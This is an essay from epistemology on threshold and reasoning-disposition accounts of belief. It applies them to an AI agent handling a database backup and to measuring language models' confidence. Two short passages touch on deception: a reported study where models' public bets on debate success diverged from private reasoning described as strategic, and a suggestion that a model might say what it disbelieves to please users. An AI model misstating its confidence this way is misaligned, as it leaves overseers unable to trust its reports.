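The preface problem makes it easier to accept that rational beliefs can be inconsistent. Suppose a historian has checked each of the 400 claims in her book and has a credence of 0.99 in each. If the errors are independent, her credence that the book contains no mistakes is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.018. She sensibly writes in the preface that some mistakes must remain. On the Lockean view, she believes each claim and also believes that at least one is false, which seems a good description of a careful and modest author. Anyone who thinks rational beliefs must be consistent has to explain what she has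 done wrong.

But a threshold permits the same thing with only two claims. If someone has a credence of 0.96 in each of two independent propositions, her credence in both together is 0.9216. If the threshold lies between those values, she believes each proposition but doesn't believe that both are true, even after thinking it over. The preface paradox shows at most that such cases can occur, but Weatherson (2016), in *Games, Beliefs and Credences*, points out that on the Lockean view they should be everywhere.

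Ganson describes a case in which a person should start to believe something just as his credence in it falls. Sherlock knows that one of the 10,000 people on a cruise ship is a murderer. The people on board are a chef, a plumber called Joe and 9,998 lawyers, and he has no evidence against anyone in particular. His credence that the chef is innocent is 0.9999, but he can't conclude that the chef is innocent and send him home, because the same reasoning would apply to everyone on the ship.

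Then Sherlock finds bloodstained plumbing tools in a chamber that hardly anyone but a plumber could enter. The chef could have got in with great difficulty, and the lawyers with even more. Sherlock's credence that Joe did it jumps to 0.999. His credence that the chef did it also rises, from 0.0001 to 0.0009, so his credence in the chef's innocence drops to 0.9991. Yet he can now reasonably conclude that the chef is innocent.

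To fit this case, the threshold for belief would have to be both above 0.9999 and below 0.9991, which is impossible. A defender of the threshold account can insist that Sherlock believed the chef was innocent all along, but then he also believed that each of the other suspects was innocent, although he knew that one of the suspects was guilty. Letting the threshold depend on how bad an error would be doesn't help either, since the discovery needn't change that.

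### A threshold that moves with the stakes

A moving threshold does help with the sandwich cases, where Sarah's credence stays the same and only the danger changes. Suppose that acting on a proposition, instead of playing safe, gains g if the proposition is true and loses l if it is false. With a credence of c, acting on it is better when c × g is greater than (1 − c) × l, which means when

c > l ÷ (l + g).

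On the kind of account that Ross and Schroeder call pragmatic credal reductivism, a person believes a proposition when her credence in it is above the level needed for the choices that matter in her situation.

Suppose deleting the old database copy without a trial restore saves work worth 1 unit, but loses 20 units if the new backup is faulty. The threshold is then 20/21, or about 0.952, and an agent with a credence of 0.98 believes the backup is complete. If the old copy also holds the only other record of customers' bookings, the loss might be 200 units. The threshold then rises to 200/201, or about 0.995, and the agent no longer believes the backup is complete, although its credence is still 0.98.

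Defining belief this way explains pragmatic encroachment. Knowledge requires justified belief, and belief requires a credence high enough to act on. So anyone who knows a proposition is justified in having a credence that makes it rational to act on it.

Only the ratio of loss to gain affects this threshold. If deletion saved 10 units and risked 200, the threshold would again be 0.952. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, makes a related claim about knowledge, which he thinks is lost when the odds are long, not merely because the stakes are high. If an auditor multiplies both the loss and the gain by ten, the decision becomes more important, but even a threshold that varies with the decision should stay the same.

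Ross and Schroeder attribute this account to Ganson and, on a natural reading, to Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath. Ganson thinks the attribution uncharitable. She thinks enough confidence is necessary for belief but not sufficient. She also thinks the relevant amount is the confidence a person in fact needs before she will act on a proposition, which may differ from the amount that would make acting rational. In her examples, Worry-Wart has ample confidence in a proposition but can't bring herself to rely on it, while Devil-May-Care relies on it with far too little confidence. Ganson says that if either believes the proposition, Devil-May-Care does.

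Her own view combines confidence with dispositions. To believe that the ice is dangerously thin, a person must be confident enough for that proposition to move them to skate warily, warn others and shudder at the thought of falling in. But confidence alone doesn't guarantee any of these dispositions. Her view therefore allows for the lottery case, in which a person is highly confident but lacks the dispositions.

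Ganson applies the view to Jessica Brown's example of a surgeon who double-checks which kidney is diseased before operating. Ganson says the surgeon believes only that it is probably the left one, and suspends judgement until the check is done. On the reasoning disposition account, the surgeon can believe that it is the left kidney while the danger overrides the default to reason from that proposition.

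### Belief as preferences that a supposition would not change

Weatherson's 2005 account defines belief without naming a threshold. To conditionalize on a proposition is to adjust one's credences to what they are on the supposition that it is true. A person believes p, he proposes, when conditionalizing on p changes none of her preferences between the options that matter. In symbols, where A ≥ B given q means that she thinks A at least as good as B on the supposition that q:

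An agent believes p if and only if, for all relevant A, B and q, A ≥ B given q exactly when A ≥ B given both p and q.

On the routine night, the agent prefers deleting the old copy to testing first, and it would still prefer this if it supposed that the backup was complete. So it believes that the backup is complete. When the bookings are at risk, it prefers to test first. But if it supposed that the backup was complete, it would prefer to delete, because a test would waste time. So it doesn't believe that the backup is complete. For this choice, the definition gives the same thresholds as before, 0.952 and 0.995.

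Weatherson's account depends heavily on which options count as relevant. He imagines a bet that wins him eternity in paradise if a statue waves back at him through some random quantum effect, and costs him a penny if it doesn't. He would take the bet, but he would decline it on the supposition that the statue won't wave. If such bets counted, he wouldn't believe that statues don't wave, and hardly anyone would believe anything. So he counts an option as relevant only if it is really open to the person and she takes it seriously, and he restricts q in a similar way.

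With that restriction, the definition counts too many propositions as beliefs. Weatherson thinks that Julius Caesar had breakfast on the morning he crossed the Rubicon, but none of Weatherson's choices would change if he supposed that Caesar ate, or if he supposed that Caesar didn't. The definition therefore implies that Weatherson believes both propositions. To prevent this, he added a clause that limits belief to propositions with a credence above 0.5.

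Under the definition, an agent can also lose a belief when almost nothing is at stake. Weatherson now uses an example of this against his earlier view. David is about to take one of two cans of chickpeas from a supermarket shelf, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being past its date. The cans are equally good choices, but on the supposition that the left one is in date, it is very slightly better. The supposition changes his preference, so by the 2005 definition he doesn't believe that the left can is in date. That is hard to accept, and the definition gives the same result for an agent choosing between two equally good backups. Weatherson answered in 2024 that David is deciding which can to take, which is a different question from which can has the higher expected utility.

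### Certainty within a context, and stability

Defining belief as credence 1 avoids arbitrary thresholds. But someone with a credence of 1 should bet on the proposition at any odds, so on this definition people would believe very little. The philosopher Roger Clarke therefore makes credence relative to a context. A person divides her credence among only the possibilities she takes seriously in that context, and she believes any proposition that gets all of it. When Renzo leaves the possibility of a faulty ticket scanner out of his table, his credence that the scanner will work is 1 in that context. High stakes bring more possibilities into the context and so end the belief. This comes close to the reasoning disposition account, except that no belief remains to be overridden when the stakes are high.

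Weatherson (2016) argues that even a credence of 1 may not be enough for belief. Two players each choose a green or a red card. Each gets $1 unless both choose red, in which case they get nothing, and each knows that the other is rational. Their situations are the same, so let x be the probability that a given player will choose green. Green is worth $1 and red is worth $x on average. If x were below 1, green would be better and a rational player would be certain to choose it, so x must be 1. But if anyone could know that both players will choose green, the players could know it too. Red would then also be worth $1, and they would have no reason to choose green over red. So nobody can know what they will choose. Weatherson thinks we shouldn't believe something if we know that we can't know it, so we shouldn't believe that both will choose green, despite the credence of 1. The argument depends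 on that assumption and on idealised players, but it is a problem for every threshold, including 1.

In Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, a rational person can believe a proposition with credence below 1 and still have consistent beliefs. A proposition is stable for her if her credence in it would stay above 0.5 after she learned anything compatible with it. She believes whatever follows from a stable proposition. If the number of possibilities is finite, an uncertain proposition is stable when each possibility it allows is more probable than all the possibilities it excludes combined.

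In the lottery, the proposition that ticket 1 will lose excludes only the possibility that ticket 1 wins, which has a probability of 0.01. Each of the 99 possibilities it allows has the same probability, so the holder doesn't believe that ticket 1 will lose. The backup is either complete, with a probability of 0.98, or faulty, with a probability of 0.02. The agent believes that it is complete because that possibility is more probable than the one it excludes.

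But if the agent also distinguishes 100 equally likely sizes for a complete file, each has a probability of only 0.0098, which is less than 0.02, so the belief disappears. Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on how a person divides up the possibilities in a context. Still, it is strange that someone could fail to believe that the file is complete because they are interested in file sizes.

### Four tests of an account of belief

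Ross and Schroeder test the moving threshold against four claims about belief that they find very hard to deny.

Someone who believes a false proposition is wrong about it. Fantl and McGrath used this claim to argue against a fixed confidence threshold for belief. Suppose the threshold is 0.98 and a person has a credence of 0.99 in something false. If she is told that she was wrong, she can fairly answer that she took no stand on whether it was true and only thought it very likely. Ross and Schroeder reply that she could give the same answer if the stakes had set the threshold at 0.98.

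The threshold theorist can answer that error comes in degrees. The squared error for a credence of 0.99 in a falsehood is about 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. But a credence of 0.6 in a falsehood has a squared error of 0.36, and a person who put the chance of rain at 0.6 wasn't wrong about whether it would rain, even if it stayed dry. The theorist still has to explain why a person starts to count as wrong at the threshold. On the reasoning disposition account, a false belief leads a person to reason as if the actual situation were impossible. Weatherson now agrees that his early theory had no good explanation of why false beliefs are incorrect.

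**Stability.** A fully rational person doesn't gain or lose a belief just because her preferences change, or because her credence in something unrelated does. The fixed threshold meets this requirement, but the moving threshold doesn't, because it implies that Stella would stop believing that steel is stronger than Styrofoam when somebody offered her a penny to bet her life on it.

Belief can also vanish in ordinary circumstances. Sarah, dining alone, likes almond butter better than tuna and tuna better than peanut butter. Her credence that the sandwich on the right is almond butter is 0.99. Suppose she grows fonder of tuna, until her preference for almond butter over tuna is a hundredth of her preference for tuna over peanut butter. The threshold for belief becomes 1/1.01, which is just over 0.99, so she stops believing that the sandwich is almond butter.

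Weatherson accepts the instability. In his 2016 example, one parent says that a salad has no nuts in it. When the other suggests packing it for their child's lunch at a pre-school that is strict about nuts, the first decides to check. Weatherson thinks the first parent believed that there were no nuts and then rationally stopped believing it, without any new evidence. That is a natural description, but it is also natural to say that the parent still believes there are no nuts, and that the stakes override the default to reason from that belief. The parent might well say, "I don't think there are any, but I'd better check."

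It is rational to believe a proposition only if the evidence significantly favours it. But if the threshold for belief moves with a person's choices, it can drop to nothing when the proposition makes no difference to any of them, because no credence is then too low to act on. Weatherson's 2005 account tries to prevent this by requiring a credence above 0.5. Ross and Schroeder respond with the example of Flip, who knows that an American penny has a 0.5005 chance of landing heads and considers whether the next one tossed by a Lithuanian xylophonist will land heads. Nothing he cares about depends on it, so the 2005 account implies that he must believe it will, though surely he could withhold judgement.

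**Consistency.** It is irrational to believe every member of a small set of related propositions that can't all be true. Gala has a credence of 2/3 in each of these:

- The number of hairs in the left half of Salvador Dalí's moustache is not divisible by three.
- The number in the right half is not divisible by three.
- The number in at least one half is divisible by three.

None of them matters to her, and 2/3 is above 0.5, so on Weatherson's early account she believes all three. (If she took the two halves to be independent, her credence in the third would be 5/9, which is still high enough.)

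A threshold theorist can answer the cases of Flip and Gala together by letting the threshold rise with the stakes but never fall below 0.95. Flip then has no belief about the coin, and Gala has none about the moustache. The credences in n propositions that can't all be true add up to at most n − 1, so they can't all be above 0.95 unless there are at least 21 propositions. This satisfies the claim about small sets but doesn't resolve the lottery case. The choice of 0.95 is arbitrary, but a defender of thresholds has already had to accept some arbitrariness.

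Every threshold account of belief has trouble with the correctness test, and the stability test distinguishes a moving threshold from a default. Ross and Schroeder explain the last three claims by treating belief as a way to save mental effort. They admit that these explanations depend on contingent facts about humans, and that the claims may be false of very different believers.

### From confidence to what goes into reasoning

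Weatherson's theory has since moved much closer to Ross and Schroeder's. In 2016 he added that a person believes a proposition only if there is some decision for which they would use a table where the proposition is true in every column. His example is the proposition that the number of games the Detroit Tigers won in 1976 is not a multiple of three. He would bet on it at even odds, but his table for that bet would include a column where it is false, so he doesn't believe it.

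By 2024 he treats belief as an input to deliberation, whereas earlier he had inferred a person's beliefs from the results of deliberation. He quotes Julia Staffel's contrast between taking a proposition for granted and giving it a high credence. This contrast explains how he can believe that the Florida Marlins won the 2003 World Series without believing an equally probable proposition about a lottery. He is willing to reason from the first but not the second.

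On Weatherson's account, special cases aside, someone who believes p must be disposed to answer any question that interests her at the time in the same way whether or not it begins with "if p". Asked how many full centuries have passed since the Battle of Agincourt, Erwin thinks of 1415 and says six. He would say six for the same reasons if the question began "If the battle was in 1415". Then someone offers him a bet that would send everyone to "The Bad Place" if the date is wrong. He declines, though he would accept on the supposition that the date is right. Weatherson says that Erwin doesn't believe the battle was in 1415 while he is considering the bet. Ross and Schroeder can say that he does believe it, and that the danger overrides his default of reasoning from it.

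Jackson accepts dualism, the view that belief and credence are both real and neither reduces to the other. She argues that several debates, including the one about pragmatic encroachment, depend on whether they concern belief or credence. Dualism directly answers Weatherson's early doubt that the two could vary independently. In an ordinary case, it seems that someone can have the same credence that a lottery ticket will lose and that their car is still where they parked it, but believe only the claim about the car.

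Ganson reports an objection to the reasoning disposition account from Weng Hong Tang. Someone who believes a proposition often also believes that there is a small chance it is false. Treating both beliefs as true would mean ignoring that chance and also taking it into account, so this person seems to have conflicting defaults. A defender could say that the belief about the chance affects reasoning only when the chance matters, for instance when an error would have serious consequences. Ganson gives much the same answer for her hybrid view, and allows that Ross and Schroeder may be able to repair their account easily.

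Ganson also doubts that an automatic default is enough for belief. A trained physicist may automatically use an idealisation that she knows is false, because it simplifies the calculation. This example weakens the suggestion that belief differs from acceptance in being automatic. Ganson therefore also requires a fairly high degree of confidence, which would be easy to add to the reasoning disposition account.

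Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, offer a different explanation of why the stakes seem to matter. In their example, Liam and Noel use the same statistical model, and both have a credence of 0.9 that Manchester City will beat Norwich City. Liam, who cares more about believing truths, believes that City will win, while Noel, who cares more about avoiding error, suspends judgement. Quanbeck and Worsnip think that neither is mistaken. The evidence is strong enough to permit belief but too weak to require it, and within that range each person has their own psychological threshold.

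Practical consequences can give someone a reason to raise their own threshold for belief without changing what the evidence justifies. This is a view about what people ought to believe, and it assumes that belief isn't simply credence above a fixed level. On this view, an auditor could find that two AI systems with equal, well-calibrated credences believe different things, though neither is defective.

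Sarah Moss compares talk of belief to loose speech. People say "it's three o'clock" at two minutes past, and they similarly say that someone believes a proposition when she is close enough to certain for the purposes at hand. Small departures from certainty can add up, as in the preface paradox, and when the stakes are higher, only smaller departures can be ignored.

### What an observer would see

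Suppose the agent's credence that the backup is complete stays at 0.98. All of these accounts are compatible with the agent deleting the old copy on the routine night and testing the backup first when the bookings are at risk, so an observer who sees only these choices can't tell the accounts apart. It would help to see whether the agent even considers that the backup might be faulty when little is at stake.

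A trivial decision during the high-stakes task, such as whether to mark the backup job as finished in a log, could also help show whether the agent still believes the backup is complete. If the danger overrides the default only where the danger is salient, the agent may still take it for granted that the backup is complete when it writes the log entry. If the agent has lost the belief, it should treat the backup as only probably complete there too, even if it makes the same entry.

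| Account | Low stakes | High stakes, same credence | Belief at high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.95 | Deletes; may or may not consider a fault | Tests first, because the expected loss is too great | Remains |
| Threshold that moves with the stakes | Deletes; may or may not consider a fault | Tests first | Goes, and returns when the stakes fall |
| Preferences unchanged by supposing p (2005) | Deletes, and would do so on the supposition that the backup is complete | Tests first, but would delete on that supposition | Goes |
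| Credence 1 in a context | Deletes without considering a fault | Considers a fault and tests first | Goes |
| Stability theory | Deletes; may or may not consider a fault | Tests first | Remains, unless the agent divides up the possibilities differently |
| Input to deliberation, with an exception clause (2024) | Deletes without considering a fault | Considers a fault and tests first | Goes while the agent is considering the risky choice |
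| Ganson's hybrid | Relies on completeness in reasoning, reports and reactions | Tests first, because it lacks the confidence to rely on completeness | Gives way to suspended judgement |
| Reasoning disposition account | Deletes without considering a fault | Considers a fault and tests first if the danger is salient; otherwise deletes | Remains, but overridden if the danger is salient |

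## Whether a language model can have beliefs or credences

The accounts of belief described so far take a person as their standard case. An auditor can apply any of them to the agent with the two database copies only if something in the system can believe that the new backup is complete.

Researchers can learn about a person's credences by offering bets, or by paying for forecasts according to the Brier score. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that neither method suits a language model, which can't receive the money and may not want it. But researchers can inspect a model far more closely than a brain. They can record its activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text, and alter them to see how the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for belief in an internal state that represents a sentence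 as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that helps determine what the model writes.

### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Researchers usually look for such a state with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. The probe receives only the activations, not the sentence that produced them. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions on the representation a probe finds, and it can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

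The first condition is accuracy. On questions where the model should know the answer, the probe's readings should mostly be true, because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does its tasks well. A representation of what is true in a fantasy novel would fail this condition, however consistent the novel. Auditors can test accuracy only on settled questions, which excludes claims like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" because there is no agreed answer to check against. On settled questions, though, truth tends to coincide with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe, so a probe that had found one of those properties instead would also pass the test.

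Coherence requires the readings to be logically consistent, or to obey the laws of probability if they are credences. They should also stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that classified more than 80 per cent of a set of common facts correctly, but the set contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing. Training the probes on other negated sentences didn't solve the problem. This result counts more against the probes than against the model, which may represent truth in a way the probes missed.

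Uniformity means that the same method of reading a model's beliefs works for every subject. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative phrasings. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity. They admit that the condition is partly for the investigator's convenience. A model could keep track of truth in a different way for each topic, but then nobody would know how to read its beliefs on a new topic. An auditor depends heavily on uniformity, because a probe trained on statements about capital cities has to work on statements about last night's backup.

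The last condition, use, is that the model relies on the representation as a believer relies on a belief. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that activations can carry information that a probe can read but that has no effect on the output. Researchers can test for use by altering the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shifted its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that the model was using the representation. The tests of reasoning discussed later include real experiments of this kind.

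None of the four conditions separates outright belief from high credence. An agent could assign a probability of 0.98 to the backup being complete, include the 2 per cent risk in every calculation, and still meet all four. On the reasoning disposition account, that agent doesn't believe that the backup is complete unless it is also disposed to ignore that risk by default.

### Whether there are credences to measure

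In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) defend three claims about the figures that researchers call a model's confidence. The first is that researchers mean the word literally, rather than as shorthand for a useful number extracted from the model. Many of them say they want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and some warn that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if they are looking for something besides calibration. It is also a reason not to infer from a good calibration score that a model has credences.

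Their second claim is that models may well have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. A model that can navigate a simulated building by text commands and then describe the layout might do so because it has degrees of confidence about where things are, or because it has learned patterns in language that are enough for the task. Probes that predict truth better than chance don't establish that a model has credences either. If a model had desires instead of beliefs, and the strength of those desires happened to match the facts, a probe could predict truth from them.

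The third, sceptical claim is that even if models have credences, the usual techniques may not measure them. When a model states its confidence, software has drawn the answer at random from several that the model could have given, so a single answer can't be a direct reading of its credence.

Researchers can instead ask the same question many times. If a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 answers to "Who directed *Fight Club*?", they may infer a credence of about 0.95. But this share depends on settings that the user chooses. The network gives each token i a score xᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, T:

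probability of token k = e^(xₖ/T) ÷ Σ e^(xᵢ/T)

Suppose the only possible answers are "yes", with a score of 2, and "no", with a score of 0. For the same network, the probability of "yes" is 0.88 at a temperature of 1, 0.98 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 2. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens, which can make almost all the sampled answers the same.

Keeling and Street think there is a good case for using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and for sampling from every token. Even with these settings, they know of no mechanism that would make the share of answers match a credence. People don't generally answer in proportion to their credences. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that Fincher directed the film would probably name him every time if they had to name one director.

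It is also possible to skip the sampling and work from the token probabilities themselves. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and adding up the probabilities of all the answers that agree, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed". Call this total as(p), and call the total for answers that disagree ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

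cr(p) = as(p) ÷ (as(p) + ds(p)).

Dividing by the sum removes the effect of evasive answers, such as refusals to discuss the subject. The definition covers every proposition that someone can phrase as a question and requires no change to the model.

Keeling and Street reject this formula because it leaves out answers like "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the proposition. Suppose one agent, asked whether the backup is complete, gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 and "no" 0.02. Another gives "yes" 0.49, "no" 0.01 and "probably" 0.50. The formula assigns both agents a credence of 0.98, though the second would answer "probably" half the time.

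Hofweber and colleagues deliberately exclude such answers. They want to be able to check whether a model outputs "I am certain" only when its credence is high, and if that answer counted towards the credence, the two would partly match by construction. This is a good reason, but the problem of the second agent remains.

Token probabilities can also change when someone rewords a question, so the formula may give a model several "credences" in one proposition. It can also give a model credences above 0.5 in both a proposition and its negation. Hofweber and colleagues see this as a possible failure of rationality in the model, not a fault in their definition. They also say they measure only revealed belief, so the method won't work on a model that can lie.

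The formula helps an auditor by giving a definite number that doesn't depend on chance. To justify calling that number a credence, the auditor would need evidence that it functions as one, for instance that the agent takes fewer risks on a proposition when the number is lower.

### Who thinks that models believe things

Some critics argue that language models have no beliefs because they only predict text. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It fails because later stages of training reward more than prediction, and because the goal of training doesn't fully describe the resulting model. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some areas. These replies rebut one argument that models lack beliefs, but they don't show that models have them.

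Hofweber and colleagues give a different reason to deny that some language models have beliefs. A false belief is a mistake, but imagining that you are a head chef when you aren't is not. A network trained only to predict text does its job when it predicts the text correctly, even if the text is false. Its internal states aren't supposed to be true, so they aren't beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this, so that the states are supposed to be true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, however, that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If the argument works, it rules out beliefs in raw text predictors but not in most of the agents an auditor is likely to encounter.

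In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they have dispositions to act. They think there is strong evidence that the models represent the world. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

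But belief also requires dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein think it is still an open question whether models have the right ones. According to interpretationism, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour, and its internal workings matter only indirectly. Beliefs and desires explain the behaviour of coding agents quite well, since these agents divide a large goal into smaller ones, write code, run tests and revise the plan when something fails. Their goals, however, come from a user's prompt, and many start each session with no memory of the last. Small changes in wording can also change what a model does, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs.

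Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein expect that, on this view, it will be easier to settle whether a language model has beliefs, because researchers have full access to its internals.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are more confident that language models can have beliefs. According to Millière and Buckner, they argue that people are justified in saying that a language model answers questions, and therefore in ascribing to it the beliefs that answering presupposes. Even if this argument is sound, it shows too little for an auditor, because saying that the maze agent believed its correct answers would not explain why it moved into walls.

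In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel holds that a belief is a pattern of dispositions. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted by them and to think less of a friend's taste if the friend buys a pair. It doesn't matter what kind of brain or network produces the pattern. But some of these are dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system with no experiences could be at most a borderline believer.

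Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree about machine consciousness for a long time, so he introduces a substitute, "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. Roughly, a language model believes* a proposition if it does the following:

- It consistently affirms the proposition when someone asks about it directly.
- It often affirms the proposition, or something in line with it, when the proposition bears on another topic.
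- It rarely denies the proposition or its obvious consequences, and rarely claims not to know.
- It commonly draws the conclusions from the proposition that matter for what it is about to write.
- It keeps these dispositions unless it receives new evidence against the proposition.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet these conditions. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then counted along the row and arrived at cobalt. He still thought that models were stable enough on common knowledge, such as the capital of France, to count as having belief*. His examples are now out of date, because much more capable models have replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

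An auditor can test for belief* without first deciding whether the agent is conscious. The conditions also come close to the reasoning disposition account, since two of them concern what the model does with a proposition when it is working on something else. But belief* doesn't guarantee that the agent takes the proposition for granted. An agent could meet all five conditions and still plan for a faulty backup, as long as it reported that the backup was complete whenever the subject came up.

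### Whether a model needs to take things for granted

The argument for the reasoning disposition account starts from human cognitive limits. Ross and Schroeder say that people with infinite cognitive resources would not need outright belief, because they could work out every decision from their credences and preferences. They describe belief as a heuristic that balances reaching good conclusions against limiting the effort of reasoning.

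A language model is the kind of very different believer that Ross and Schroeder allow for, but its resources are also finite. It can read a limited amount of text at once, perform a limited amount of computation for each token, and write a reasoning trace of limited length. Suppose a model needs 20 tokens to fill in one column of a decision table like Renzo's, and can write a million tokens. It can fill 50,000 columns, but 16 yes-or-no possibilities require 65,536. A model that could write a thousand times as much could handle only about ten more possibilities.

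Renzo could have done less work by keeping his two-column table and adding 0.0001 of each fare to the expected costs, which gives the same totals as the four-column table. A model could do this for thousands of separate risks, or write a program to do it. The method fails when risks interact, as when a fault in the backup matters only if the main database also breaks down. It also can't account for a possibility that nobody has listed. An agent that calculates the risk of a damaged file may never consider that the job copied the wrong database.

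So a model has to leave some possibilities out, sometimes without first reasoning about which ones. Choosing what to leave out takes tokens, and so does deciding how to choose, so reasoning before every choice would lead to the regress that Ross and Schroeder describe for people.

This doesn't establish that a model has defaults of the kind Ross and Schroeder call beliefs. They can also appeal to everyday experience in the human case, but for a model that evidence has to come from experiments. A spam filter also has finite resources and ignores almost everything, but it has no default that the harm from an error could override. A language model might leave out the chance of a faulty backup just because texts about freeing disk space seldom mention one, and raising the stakes might then make no difference.

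The best balance between the two aims may also differ for a machine. If a longer trace costs only a few cents, it makes sense for an agent to consider possibilities that a busy person would ignore, and so to have fewer defaults. Operators often limit how long a model can reason, and the same model might ignore the chance of a fault under a tight limit but consider it under a generous one. An auditor should therefore keep the limit fixed when raising the stakes. Otherwise the effect of longer reasoning could look like an override.

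Ross and Schroeder's point that dropping a belief and forming it again wastes effort is clearly weaker for machines. A typical language model draws on all the earlier text in the conversation each time it produces a token. Evidence for a belief, such as a backup log, is therefore still available, and using it again takes little extra computation. A model could still override a belief without dropping it, but saving effort gives less reason to expect this.

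### What would hold the belief

If a language model has beliefs, they might be stored in its trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the weights store a model's dispositional representations, while its activations carry the occurrent ones. However, the philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state isn't a belief unless the believer can change it in response to strong evidence. If she is right, fixed weights hold no beliefs. The model could still have beliefs during a conversation, because it can adjust its answers to new information in the text.

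In the backup example, the weights can't hold the whole belief, because training ended before last night's backup ran. They may contain a general assumption that a job has worked if it ends without an error. Anything the agent believes about this backup must also depend on the log it has read in the conversation.

A second candidate for the believer is the individual conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein offer this as one reply to the problem of instability. If a model plays chess in one session and writes poetry in another, there may be two agents, each with its own beliefs and desires. If the weights are the believer, 95 answers of "David Fincher" out of 100 are evidence about how confident one believer is. But if each conversation is a separate believer, the same answers show that 95 of 100 believers named Fincher, without revealing how confident any of them was. Measurements of confidence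 therefore have to distinguish a model from its separate runs.

A third candidate is the persona, the character that the model's text presents. It is usually a helpful assistant, but instructions can make it a cautious database administrator or a hurried contractor. Suppose that, after reading the same log, the agent takes the backup's completeness for granted as the contractor but not as the administrator. Perhaps the two personas have different beliefs. Or perhaps the model accepts different premises for different roles, like the lawyer who assumes her client's innocence, and its own belief is whatever stays the same across roles. This second reading resembles Goldstein and Levinstein's other reply to instability, which is that a model might have one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it.

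For the deletion, it makes sense to test the conversation first, because it contains the log and the plan and produces the command. The auditor can then repeat the test with the same log in new conversations and with other personas. If the agent takes the backup for granted every time, the source is probably a general assumption in the weights. If it does so only as the contractor, the auditor can start by examining the instructions that set up that role.

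## Measuring an AI system's degree of confidence

An auditor has five ways to measure how confident the agent is that the new backup is complete. The auditor can ask the agent for a probability, read one from its token probabilities, count how often its repeated answers agree, train a probe on its activations, or infer a probability from its choices. These methods often give different numbers, and even a well-calibrated number can have little influence on what the agent does.

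### Asking for a probability

Asking a model how confident it is is easy and works on any model. Companies that run the strongest models often hide the models' token probabilities, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues relied on stated figures. They warn that such a figure may partly reflect the prompt's wording or how the model follows instructions, rather than its uncertainty.

Confidence measurements can be badly wrong if a model misreads the scale. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi about events after their training ended. Each model had to answer yes or no and then give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50 only once. If it had used the scale as instructed, it would have answered "yes" almost every time and been right on about 40 per cent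 of the questions, the share whose answer was "yes". It was right on 65 per cent, so it must often have answered "no" and then given its confidence in "no". Nel reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, the worst of the five, but much of that error probably comes from this misreading. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best ECE, 0.120, and gave figures below 50 on 177 questions, so it seems to have used the scale as intended.

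It also matters whether the auditor asks for a confidence figure before or after the model reasons. As *CALIBER* (2026) explains, only a figure stated afterwards can reflect the results of that reasoning.

A model's stated confidence may also depend on who will see it. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models bet on their own success in a debate and also wrote private reasoning. Their bets differed from this reasoning most often when the bets were public. In that condition, the two did not match in 20.4 per cent of the cases where the reasoning contained a figure, and some of the private text openly described the bet as strategic.

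### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Reading token probabilities avoids the randomness of a sampled answer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked models whether they could answer a question correctly, and calculated their confidence from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", much as Hofweber and colleagues propose. They then trained seven fairly small models on new facts. All seven answered more questions correctly after training, but in six the confidence figure became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. An auditor who has checked this method on one version of a model therefore needs to check it again after an update.

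The probability also changes as the model writes. When Fu and colleagues asked a model the question at successive points in its solution to a maths problem, the probability moved closer to 0 or 1 as the solution grew longer.

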